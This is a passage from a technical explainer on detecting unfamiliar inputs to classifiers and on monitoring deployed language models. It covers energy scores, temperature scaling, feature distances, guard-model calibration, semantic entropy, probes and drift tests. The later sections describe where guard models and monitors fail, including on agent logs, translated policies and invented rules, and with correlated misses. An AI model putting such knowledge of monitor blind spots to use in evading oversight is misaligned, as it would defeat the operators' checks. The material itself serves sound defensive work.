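| 4, 1 | 95% | 4 | 4.05 |
| −4, −7 | 95% | −4 | −3.95 |

The probability is the same in both rows, while the other two scores fall by 8. The three are linked by a simple identity:

log(highest probability) = highest logit − energy score

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the signal. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates this with a familiar image and a photograph of a house number. The classifier gave them confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were much easier to tell apart.

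The energy score and the highest logit usually give similar results. The energy score is always larger, but by at most log K for K classes, which is 0.69 for two classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

Low logits are only a rough sign of unfamiliarity. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all of them would leave the training loss unchanged, and training doesn't directly teach the classifier to give low logits to unfamiliar inputs. A score computed from the outputs is also affected by the classifier's overconfidence, even when it avoids softmax. In the earlier example of a ReLU network, multiplying an input by 50 raised its logits from 1.5 and 2.3 to 26 and 17. This raised its energy score from 2.7 to 26, so the detector would rate the distorted input as far more familiar than the original.

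### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training. It divides every logit by one number, T, before softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An engineer chooses the temperature T that makes the correct labels most likely on a labeled validation set. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) calls temperature scaling the most widely used post-hoc correction. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. For logits of 4 and 1, the classifier's confidence is 95% at T = 1, 82% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.8. The order of the logits stays the same, so the classifier picks the same class as before.

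For such a simple method, temperature scaling works very well on familiar data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that it reduced the expected calibration error of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 from 3.5–4.6% to 1.1–1.8%.

Temperature scaling fits its temperature, T, to familiar data, and unfamiliar data may need a different T. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), temperature scaling improved the calibration of recent image models on familiar and mildly corrupted images. At the two most severe levels of corruption, it raised the calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on clear satellite images left the error on shifted images essentially unchanged.

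The correction can even go in the wrong direction. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two networks and two conditions on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The networks were underconfident on CheXpert, so all four temperatures were below 1 (0.75 to 0.82). On X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR, the same temperatures changed the calibration error only slightly and inconsistently, but they raised confidence on wrong answers in all four cases. That increase is expected, because a temperature below 1 pushes every probability away from 50%, whether the answer is right or wrong. The mixed effect on calibration is more informative, because it shows that a correction that suited CheXpert did not suit MIMIC-CXR.

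Temperature scaling also can't separate the logits 4, 1 from −4, −7, because dividing both pairs by the same number leaves their differences equal.

### Distances between features

Another family of scores uses the features from the network's last layer before the logits. An image classifier may represent each picture as about 2,000 numbers in this layer. If familiar pictures form clusters in this feature space, a picture far from every cluster is probably unfamiliar.

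The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class. An engineer computes the average features μ_c of each class c, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. For an input with features h, the distance is

min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix adjusts for how much familiar images vary in each direction. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 0.25. An image 2 units from the class average on the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away on the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16.

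The nearest-neighbor score (kNN) measures the distance from a new image's features to the k-th closest features in a stored set of training images, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes. Gupta and colleagues average the distances to the k closest images instead. Neither version assumes that classes have a particular shape, but both require the system to store the training features and search them for every input.

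ViM uses both features and logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, measures how much of a new input's features lie outside them, and compares that amount with the input's logits.

Distance scores avoid one weakness of output scores. When a ReLU network's logits grow without limit, its features must grow too. This moves the features away from the stored training features, so a distance score can flag the input.

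But Li and colleagues' objection still applies to distances, because features learned to separate the known classes may not separate them from anything else. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes the same difficulty for new classes that resemble the known ones, because their images activate the known classes' features almost the way familiar images do. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) argues that adapting a model to one task damages the general features that would help it recognize unfamiliar text.

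The Mahalanobis score can fail badly for this reason. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an ImageNet classifier on SSB-hard, a set of new classes similar to those in ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while a relative version reached 0.72. The relative version also fits a single distribution to all the classes together and subtracts the distance to that distribution, so differences common among all images count for less.

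### Changing the activations

Some methods use an existing score, usually the energy score, but change the features just before the network computes its logits. They leave the stored weights unchanged.

ReAct limits each feature to a maximum value τ, which an engineer sets from a high percentile of the values on familiar data:

h′ = min(h, τ)

Suppose a feature rarely exceeds 2 on familiar images, but an unfamiliar image raises it to 20. If the feature's weight for "cat" is 0.5, it adds 10 to the "cat" logit. Capping the feature at τ = 2 reduces that contribution to 1, which lowers the energy score.

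ASH removes the smaller activations and simplifies the rest, for example by scaling them up. SCALE keeps all of them and multiplies them by

exp(sum of all activations / sum of the largest activations)

For activations of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the two largest add up to 9 out of 12, so the factor is exp(12/9), or about 3.8. For 11, 1, 0 and 0, the two largest add up to the full 12, so the factor is exp(12/12), or about 2.7. SCALE therefore applies a larger factor to inputs whose activity is spread over many features, a pattern more typical of familiar images.

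These adjustments rely on familiar and unfamiliar inputs producing particular patterns of activation, which doesn't happen in every network. In Park and colleagues' tests, ASH had the best average AUROC of 13 older methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, at 0.89 against 0.84 for the plain energy score. With RegNet, another type of network, ASH scored 0.78 and the energy score 0.93. On CIFAR-10, ASH scored 0.77 and the energy score 0.90. An engineer who adds one of these adjustments should compare it with the unmodified score on the same network.

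### Gradients and curvature

A gradient shows how much an output would change if the weights or the input changed slightly. GradNorm measures the size of a gradient for the last layer's weights, on the assumption that it is larger for familiar inputs. That assumption doesn't always hold. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured GradNorm's AUROC as 0.57 on ImageNet and 0.44 on CIFAR-100, using networks of other types.

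Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes. Park and colleagues found that the training loss curves more sharply around unfamiliar inputs. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature in any direction was 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on near outliers and 3,417 on far ones.

Computing the curvature for all of a network's weights takes too long for most live systems. FOLD, the method that Park and colleagues published in June 2026, computes it only with respect to the last layer's features. It takes the energy score as its function and adds up the second derivatives. With wₖ for the last-layer weights of class k, this sum can be written as

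Σₖ pₖ · ‖wₖ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σₖ pₖwₖ

A higher score means a less familiar input. The score is high when the classifier splits its probability between classes with very different weights. For two classes, it is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between their weights, where p is the predicted probability of one class. If that squared distance is 4, a 95% prediction scores 0.19 and a 50% prediction scores 1. A split between two breeds of dog would usually score lower than the same split between a dog and a truck.

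In this form, FOLD depends only on the class probabilities, so it can't distinguish logits of 4 and 1 from logits of −4 and −7. Park and colleagues therefore divide the features by a power of their length, ‖h‖^α, before computing the logits. This works like a separate temperature for each input.

The right α varies a lot between datasets. On CIFAR-10, FOLD did best with α = 1, which removes the length completely. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the same setting reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.62.

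Park and colleagues choose α with a validation set that includes sample outliers. They also offer AutoFOLD, which replaces those outliers with familiar examples from which the correct class's logit has been deleted. The table gives average AUROCs over four familiar datasets.

| Method | α chosen with sample outliers | α chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
| FOLD | 0.872 | 0.862 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 0.879 | 0.862 |

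kNN scored 0.862, and ReAct with the energy score scored 0.863. The improvement of 1.63 percentage points that Park and colleagues report is for FOLD with ReAct, and it disappears without sample outliers. The comparison puts AutoFOLD at a slight disadvantage, because researchers often tune the older methods on sample outliers too. AutoFOLD runs almost as fast as the classifier alone, while kNN needs a search for every input.

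Park and colleagues present the mathematical argument for FOLD as intuition, not a guarantee. It covers two classes whose features follow normal distributions, and it assumes that unfamiliar inputs are, on average, no further from the boundary between the classes than familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs that produce very large logits break this assumption, and these are the inputs on which a classifier is most overconfident.

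### Results on near and far outliers

The table averages Park and colleagues' results for one ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50. The near outliers are SSB-hard and NINCO, a hand-checked collection of difficult images. The far outliers are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs.

| Score | What it needs | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Logits | 0.76 | 0.85 |
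| Highest probability after temperature scaling | Logits, labeled validation data | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Highest logit | Logits | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Energy | Logits | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | Features, training statistics | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features, training statistics | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| kNN | Features, stored training features | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | Features, logits, training statistics | 0.72 | 0.93 |
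| ReAct with energy | Features, last-layer weights, a clipping limit | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | Features, last-layer weights | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| FOLD | Features, last-layer weights, sample outliers | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the model's highest probability as a baseline score in 2017. Later scores have improved on it by up to 0.11 on far outliers but by only about 0.02 on near ones. *Don't Replace, Complement*, from November 2026, still describes post-hoc methods as highly effective on far outliers and weaker on near ones.

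Even ASH, which has the highest far AUROC, would perform poorly on near outliers in practice. Its FPR95 is 63% on the near sets, compared with 19% on the far sets.

A method can gain on far outliers while losing on near ones. kNN does much better than the highest probability on textures (0.97 against 0.82) but much worse on SSB-hard (0.63 against 0.72). *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports large gains on far outliers, especially textures, and a consistent loss on SSB-hard for a new method on ImageNet. An average over both kinds would hide the loss from someone who mainly expects new classes similar to the old ones.

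The ranking of the methods also changes between classifiers. In one set of ImageNet results from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the energy score averaged 0.82 on near outliers with or without ReAct. GEN, a form of entropy computed from the class probabilities, reached 0.85. GEN doesn't use the information about logit size that the energy score adds, so that information isn't always the most useful.

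The gap between near and far is smaller for CIFAR-10 classifiers. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports near and far AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.91 for the highest probability, and 0.84 and 0.90 for the Mahalanobis score. Results on CIFAR-10 alone therefore make detectors look more dependable on similar classes than they are on ImageNet.

### When stored statistics go stale

All of these results compare unfamiliar images with familiar ones that still look like the training data. In use, a dirty camera or a change in the weather can affect familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. In March 2026, Lee and colleagues tested detectors under this kind of drift by applying 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at the highest severity to both groups of images. The table gives average AUROCs for a RegNet classifier trained on ImageNet, with five sets of unfamiliar images.

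| Score | Uses training statistics | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | No | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Energy | No | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| kNN | Yes | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| ViM | Yes | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | 0.91 | 0.51 |

On corrupted images, kNN and ViM did worse than chance, tending to rate familiar images as less familiar than unfamiliar ones. Their stored features describe clean images, so once corruption has moved every input away from those features, distance is a poor guide to which inputs belong to a new class. The relative Mahalanobis score was the best of these five on the original images but did no better than chance on the corrupted ones, so an engineer who tested only on clean data would have chosen it.

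The pattern was much weaker on CIFAR-100. kNN fell from 0.81 to 0.65 and energy from 0.77 to 0.64, so kNN still scored slightly higher. That network was trained on heavily altered images, which may have kept its features more stable under corruption. Scores based on stored statistics are therefore not always worse under drift, but they can fail much more severely.

Statistics also become outdated when the model changes. Gupta and colleagues applied 14 detectors to networks that kept learning new CIFAR-100 classes. The highest probability, highest logit, energy and entropy were the most reliable scores across training methods, while the Mahalanobis score performed substantially worse in almost every setting. Engineers need to recompute such statistics each time they update a model, which requires access to suitable data.

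### Detectors that adapt during use

Lee and colleagues' own method, DART, avoids stored training statistics by learning from the inputs it receives. It keeps two average feature vectors, one for inputs that seem familiar and one for those that don't. At the start, it divides the first batch into two groups by their highest probability. After that, it scores each input by its distances to the two averages:

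score = 1 − d(familiar) / [d(familiar) + d(unfamiliar)]

An input at a distance of 2 from the familiar average and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.75. DART uses these scores to divide each new batch into familiar and unfamiliar groups, then moves each average slightly towards its new group. It does this for several layers of the network and combines the results, because noise and blur affect different layers.

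If the initial groups are wrong, the two averages can end up reversed and stay that way. DART regularly checks them against the classifier's confidence and swaps them when they seem reversed. In tests without this check, detection collapsed under some types of corruption.

On ImageNet, DART reached an AUROC of 0.96 on original images and 0.89 on corrupted ones. On the corrupted images, the next-best method scored 0.80 and OODD, an earlier adaptive method, scored 0.74. OODD outperformed DART on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with 0.84 against 0.78. OODD updates its record of unfamiliar features during use but keeps its record of familiar ones fixed.

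The main tests favored DART because half of each batch was unfamiliar and all the unfamiliar images in a stream came from one collection. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five collections, the AUROC fell to 0.68. They consider such a mixture unrealistic, since a car's camera may capture a new type of vehicle but not a medical scan.

A stream with few unfamiliar inputs is a bigger concern. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced batches can make the averages unstable. They report that, with a more careful start, DART still worked when only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar. A batch with no unfamiliar inputs would be harder, because DART would still divide it into two groups and move its unfamiliar average towards familiar images. Operators would need to test DART on long periods of ordinary inputs before relying on it.

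### Approximating an ensemble without retraining

A deep ensemble requires training several networks. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) try to approximate the ensemble's uncertainty with one trained model. A credal prediction is a set of plausible probability distributions instead of a single one, so the probability of "cat" might range from 60% to 90%.

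Their method, published in March 2026, asks how far the model's predictions could move before they fitted the training data noticeably worse. It adds a constant t to the logit of one class on every training example, then recalculates the likelihood of the training labels. It finds the lowest and highest t that keep the likelihood above a chosen fraction α of its original value, and repeats this for every class. These limits need computing only once. For a new input where a class has probability p, the shifted probability is

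p·eᵗ / (1 − p + p·eᵗ)

If t can range from −1 to 1, a 95% prediction becomes a range from 87% to 98%, and a 50% prediction becomes a range from 27% to 73%. The method's single score is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest.

Hofman and colleagues compared this with ensembles on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs for their method at α = 0.95 and for an ensemble of ten networks that also produces credal predictions.

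| Unfamiliar images | One adjusted model | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.885 | 0.953 |
| Places365 | 0.862 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.907 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet | 0.826 | 0.886 |

The single model loses between 0.04 and 0.07. One network took 36 minutes to train, and the ensemble of ten took almost six hours. The ensemble also took nearly eight times as long to make predictions.

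One likely reason the method falls short of an ensemble is that the formula's limits on t are the same for every input, so the range depends only on the probabilities the classifier already gave. Disagreement among an ensemble's members provides information that no single member's output contains. The adjusted model lacks this information, so if it assigns a 99% probability to "cat" for an image of an airplane, the range stays narrow.

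The adjusted model may not even detect unfamiliar inputs better than plain confidence does. Park and colleagues' figures for the highest probability on CIFAR-10 are 0.915 for house numbers, 0.889 for Places365 and 0.872 for CIFAR-100, all slightly above the adjusted model's. The two studies used different networks, so a direct comparison is still needed.

The result also depends heavily on α. At α = 0.8, the AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.74, but at α = 0.4 they were between 0.30 and 0.39, well below chance. An operator without sample outliers would have little basis for choosing an α that works well for detection.

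The method's advantage is that it needs only logits and labeled examples. Hofman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text, and to TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables of data. For TabPFN, they used the ranges to choose which examples to label next, and accuracy rose faster than with random choices. They also tested a score based on a normal distribution fitted to each class's features, using the same kind of CIFAR-10 network without retraining it. This score did better than the credal method on four of the five unfamiliar sets, with AUROCs of 0.97 on house numbers, Places365 and ImageNet, so an operator who can read the model's features should try a feature-based score first.

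## Guard models and monitors around a deployed system

Someone who buys access to a language model often sees only its replies, not its logits or internal features, and so can't compute most scores for single inputs. They can still use a second model to check inputs or replies, ask the same question several times, or monitor how the traffic as a whole changes.

### How guard models work and what they cost

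A guard model is a separate classifier, usually a small language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. An input guard checks the user's request before the main model answers. An output guard checks the reply, normally together with the request. Some guards check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a file.

Developers usually build a guard model by fine-tuning a language model on labeled conversations to give the right verdict as its next word. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes the guard's confidence by applying softmax to the logits of the two verdict words. As with the cat-or-dog classifier, neither output means "unable to judge", even if the request is in a language the guard never learned.

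A guard runs on every request, so it has to be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guard that outputs a single token. Excluding network time, its median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 60 milliseconds. Guards that reason before giving a verdict are slower. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), reasoning raised the average time per prompt from 0.07 to 0.66 seconds.

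When a guard checks an agent several times per task, the delays add up. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per call and ran about four times per task, which accounted for 7% of total task time. *ADTGuard* (2026) monitors the main model's internal states during generation, so it can act before the reply is complete. This increased the time to generate a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. Many applications could accept such delays, so how often the verdicts are right matters more.

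### Calibration of guard models

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Even the lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

Calibration also depended on which model had written the replies. Llama-Guard2's calibration error was 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr. The Qwen replies may have been few or easy, because two other guards classified all of them correctly. Still, an operator who replaces the main model should test the guard again, since the new model's writing style may be unfamiliar to it.

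Newer guards do better, but they can still rely on superficial cues. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, blame the usual training method, which teaches a guard to predict one word and so rewards any fragment that happens to predict it. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each label explains the whole text:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

It estimates these probabilities by hiding some of the words and measuring how well a language model fills them in under each label. By default it does this for three sets of hidden words under each label, so it processes every text six times. On held-out benchmarks, its average calibration error was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate conventional guards.

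Lek and colleagues also tested harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". LLaDA-Guard passed 88% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard 80%, WildGuard 77% and the smallest Granite Guardian only 28%. The largest ShieldGemma passed 98% but did badly at flagging unsafe text in the other tests, so a low false-alarm rate is not enough to recommend a guard.

### Unfamiliar formats, languages and policies

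A guard may fail when the same kind of harm appears in an unfamiliar format. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on ATBench, which contains logs of agents' actions, and on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, where the guard must apply a written policy. The table gives F1 for flagging unsafe cases, then calibration error, both as percentages.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
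|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, for requests and replies | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| AgentDoG 4B, for agent logs | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, for policies | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

On ordinary requests and replies, the same Qwen3Guard model had F1 scores between 66% and 86% and calibration errors below 10%. An operator who tested it only on such inputs would have no warning of the results in the table.

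Part of the drop occurs because guards trained to judge safety are being tested on policy compliance. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) distinguishes the two and reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often label clear policy violations as safe. An agent can break a company's rule without doing anything a general safety guard has learned to classify as dangerous.

Pham and colleagues built UniGuard by training the Qwen3Guard model in the first row on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats, such as a request, a conversation and an agent log. They penalized the guard when its confidence on one version differed from the average probability it gave the correct label on the others, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence.

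Without this penalty, F1 barely changed, but the calibration error rose to between 25% and 38%. Temperature scaling reduced the error only to between 12% and 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the guard trained with the penalty. A guard's calibration, like that of the model it protects, can therefore be improved during or after training, and here the training-time method worked better.

The better calibration makes it easier to send uncertain cases to a reviewer. UniGuard decided 73% to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% for the version without the penalty, although that version was more accurate on the cases it decided. The training data already included agent logs, so ATBench tested only a new kind of log. Pham and colleagues do not claim that the guard can handle new kinds of harm.

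Good results on a new benchmark can be misleading for a similar reason. The guard in *LPG* (2026) scored 96.4 on HarmBench and 84.1 on WildGuardTest, neither of which was in its training data. But both are general safety benchmarks, and their contents may still closely resemble its training texts.

Language is a clearer case of unfamiliar input. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started from questions written by experts in six African countries, generated policies and conversations in English, and translated them into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for six of the eight guards they tested.

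| Guard | All in English | Translated conversation, English policy | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |

When the policy was translated too, the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard lost much more performance than the 20B version. PolyGuard, which was built for many languages, did not get worse, but it was already weak in English. Some of the losses may come from the translations, because Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and native speakers checked samples in only four of the ten languages.

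Policies can also be unfamiliar. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a list of rules, and counted an answer as correct only if it named every broken rule and no others. The test has three levels. The first has about 16 independent rules, the second has about 29 and adds exceptions and conditions, and the third has about 33, expressed in invented concepts that no model could have encountered before.

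| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This standard is strict. A guard that judged each of 33 rules correctly 94% of the time would get the whole list right only 13% of the time if its errors were independent. A simple verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be easier. The comparison between levels is still informative, and it suggests checking one rule at a time. Doing so greatly improved the dedicated guard's results on rules with exceptions, but required about 29 calls instead of one. It helped much less with the invented concepts.

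### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Guard models screen for harmful content, so most would pass a polite reply with a wrong date. To catch factual errors without a second trained model, an operator can ask the main model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. Comparing their exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Vienna" and "She was born in Vienna" are the same answer. In the procedure described in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can judge.

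Suppose an operator asks ten times where a little-known composer was born. Six answers mean Vienna, three mean Graz and one means Linz. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the share of answers in each group as its probability, so the entropy is

−(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.3 · log 0.3 + 0.1 · log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The highest possible value for ten answers is log 10, or 2.30.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
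|---|---|
| All ten mean Vienna | 0 |
| Nine Vienna, one Graz | 0.33 |
| Six Vienna, three Graz, one Linz | 0.90 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

The operator flags the question if the entropy is above a threshold. This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with a closed model, but it has to generate ten answers instead of one. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of the entropy. If the model names another city 5% of the time, all ten answers will still agree in about 60% of cases.

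A more serious weakness is that the method can miss mistakes a model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations and describe as a subset of hallucinations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it with five samples per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

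Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long replies from four Qwen3 models against the web. When one false claim directly followed another, the second claim's semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower than the first's. Once a model has written something false, it continues as if the claim were established. These follow-on errors outnumbered the initial ones by almost four to one, so an entropy threshold that catches most initial errors could miss many of the later ones. The largest of the four models had only 8 billion parameters, and much stronger models may behave differently.

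### Probes on internal activations

An operator who can read a model's internal features can train a probe on them. In its simplest form, a probe takes the features h at one point in the text and computes

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. The main model does not change, and the probe adds almost no computation.

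Probes can detect errors that repeated sampling misses. In *The Confidence Manifold*, they reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, far above semantic entropy. A model may therefore contain some internal sign that a common misconception is false even when it consistently repeats it.

A probe's ability to catch confident errors is much less certain to carry over to new subjects. The linear probe that Damani and colleagues compared with RLCR was far worse calibrated on unseen datasets, and Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence follows accuracy only near its training data. A probe could therefore learn to catch confident errors in medicine but miss them in law.

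*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains the probe to predict semantic entropy instead of accuracy. The operator needs repeated samples to train the probe but not to use it, and no one has to label the training answers as right or wrong. These probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on accuracy, which fits the finding of Yax and colleagues. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss every error that the model repeats across samples. For a narrow application with plenty of labeled examples, a probe trained on accuracy is probably better, as long as the operator retests it whenever the subject changes.

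### Monitoring the whole stream

Some changes can't be seen in any single input. The Epic sepsis model, for example, did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients. If a hospital starts to treat twice as many of these patients, each record may still look familiar. A monitor can detect the change by comparing a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch from a period when the system worked well.

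The usual tool for comparing two batches of inputs is a two-sample test. It measures how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both batches came from the same distribution. Images and text have too many dimensions to compare directly, so in *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of reducing them to a few numbers first. The best general approach was to pass both batches through an already trained classifier and test whether its class probabilities differed between them.

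They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class, which finds the largest gap between the two batches in the share of inputs below any given value. With 100 inputs in each batch, the gap must exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 10,000 it must exceed 0.019. If 5% of recent inputs are unfamiliar and the rest are unchanged, the underlying gap is at most 0.05, so a test with 100 inputs per batch would rarely detect it. A classifier with ten classes needs ten tests, and each is commonly run at the 0.5% level to keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%.

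A simpler monitor counts how often an existing detector raises a flag. The detector in the earlier example flags 5% of familiar inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones. The table shows roughly how many inputs an operator needs for a 90% chance of noticing a rise in the flag rate, with a 1% risk of a false alarm. The last column shows how many unfamiliar inputs the system has answered by then.

| Unfamiliar share | Flag rate | Inputs needed | Unfamiliar inputs answered |
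|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | – | – |
| 1% | 5.65% | 15,000 | 45 |
| 5% | 8.25% | 700 | 10 |
| 20% | 18% | 60 | 4 |

At 1,000 inputs a day, the monitor would detect a 20% share of unfamiliar inputs within two hours and a 1% share after about two weeks. For small shares, halving the share roughly quadruples the number of inputs needed. Stream monitoring is therefore good at detecting a broken camera or a new group of users, but it does not protect against a single dangerous input.

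Such a monitor could have caught the jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. By the same calculation, about 100 patients would have been enough to detect the change, or somewhat more because the same patients appear on consecutive days.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. A monitor that runs every hour, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, will raise one about every four days even if nothing changes. With enough inputs, a test will also detect harmless differences, such as slightly brighter camera images.

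### Estimating accuracy without labels

After a drift alarm, an operator wants to know whether the model has become less accurate, but correct labels may take weeks to arrive. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. If that average is 85% on this week's inputs, the operator expects 85% of the answers to be right. The error in this estimate cannot exceed the expected calibration error on the same inputs, because overconfident and underconfident groups can cancel out in the average.

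Calibration may get worse at the same time as accuracy. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a model that looks at images of a robot and estimates the probability that it completed its task. Averaging these probabilities gives an estimate of the robot's success rate without anyone checking the results. The calibration error was 0.032 on the SO-101 robot arm, so the estimate could be off by up to 3 percentage points there. In unseen settings the error was 0.148, which raises that limit to 15 points. The probabilities in those settings were mostly too low, so the estimate would understate the robot's success rate.

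Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy using a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. If a model is right on 90% of labeled validation data, they find the confidence that 90% of its validation answers exceed. If that threshold is 0.62 and only 75% of this week's answers exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. This method corrects for general overconfidence but assumes that the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

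That assumption fails when inputs belong to new classes. If the cat-or-dog classifier receives only airplanes and labels them all "cat" with 95% confidence, the average estimates accuracy at 95% and the threshold estimates it at 100%, but the true accuracy is zero. These estimates are most useful for deciding when to label a fresh sample. By checking 100 randomly chosen answers, an operator can measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 8 percentage points without assuming anything about confidence.

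### When a second check helps

If two checks each miss 10% of the model's errors, together they miss 1%, but only if their misses are independent. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ · √[m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)]

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, they both miss the same error at a rate of 1% + 9% · ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 raises this joint miss rate from 1% to 3.25%, more than triple the rate for uncorrelated misses. If the checks always miss the same errors, the second catches no errors that the first missed.

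Unfamiliar inputs can create this correlation even when the checks have nothing else in common. Suppose that 10% of the errors occur on unfamiliar inputs, where each check misses 55%, and that each misses only 5% of the others. Both still miss 10% overall. If they are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is

0.9 · 0.05² + 0.1 · 0.55² = 3.25%

About 93% of the errors that get past both checks are then on unfamiliar inputs. A second check helps least on these inputs, which are the ones where the operator most needs it.

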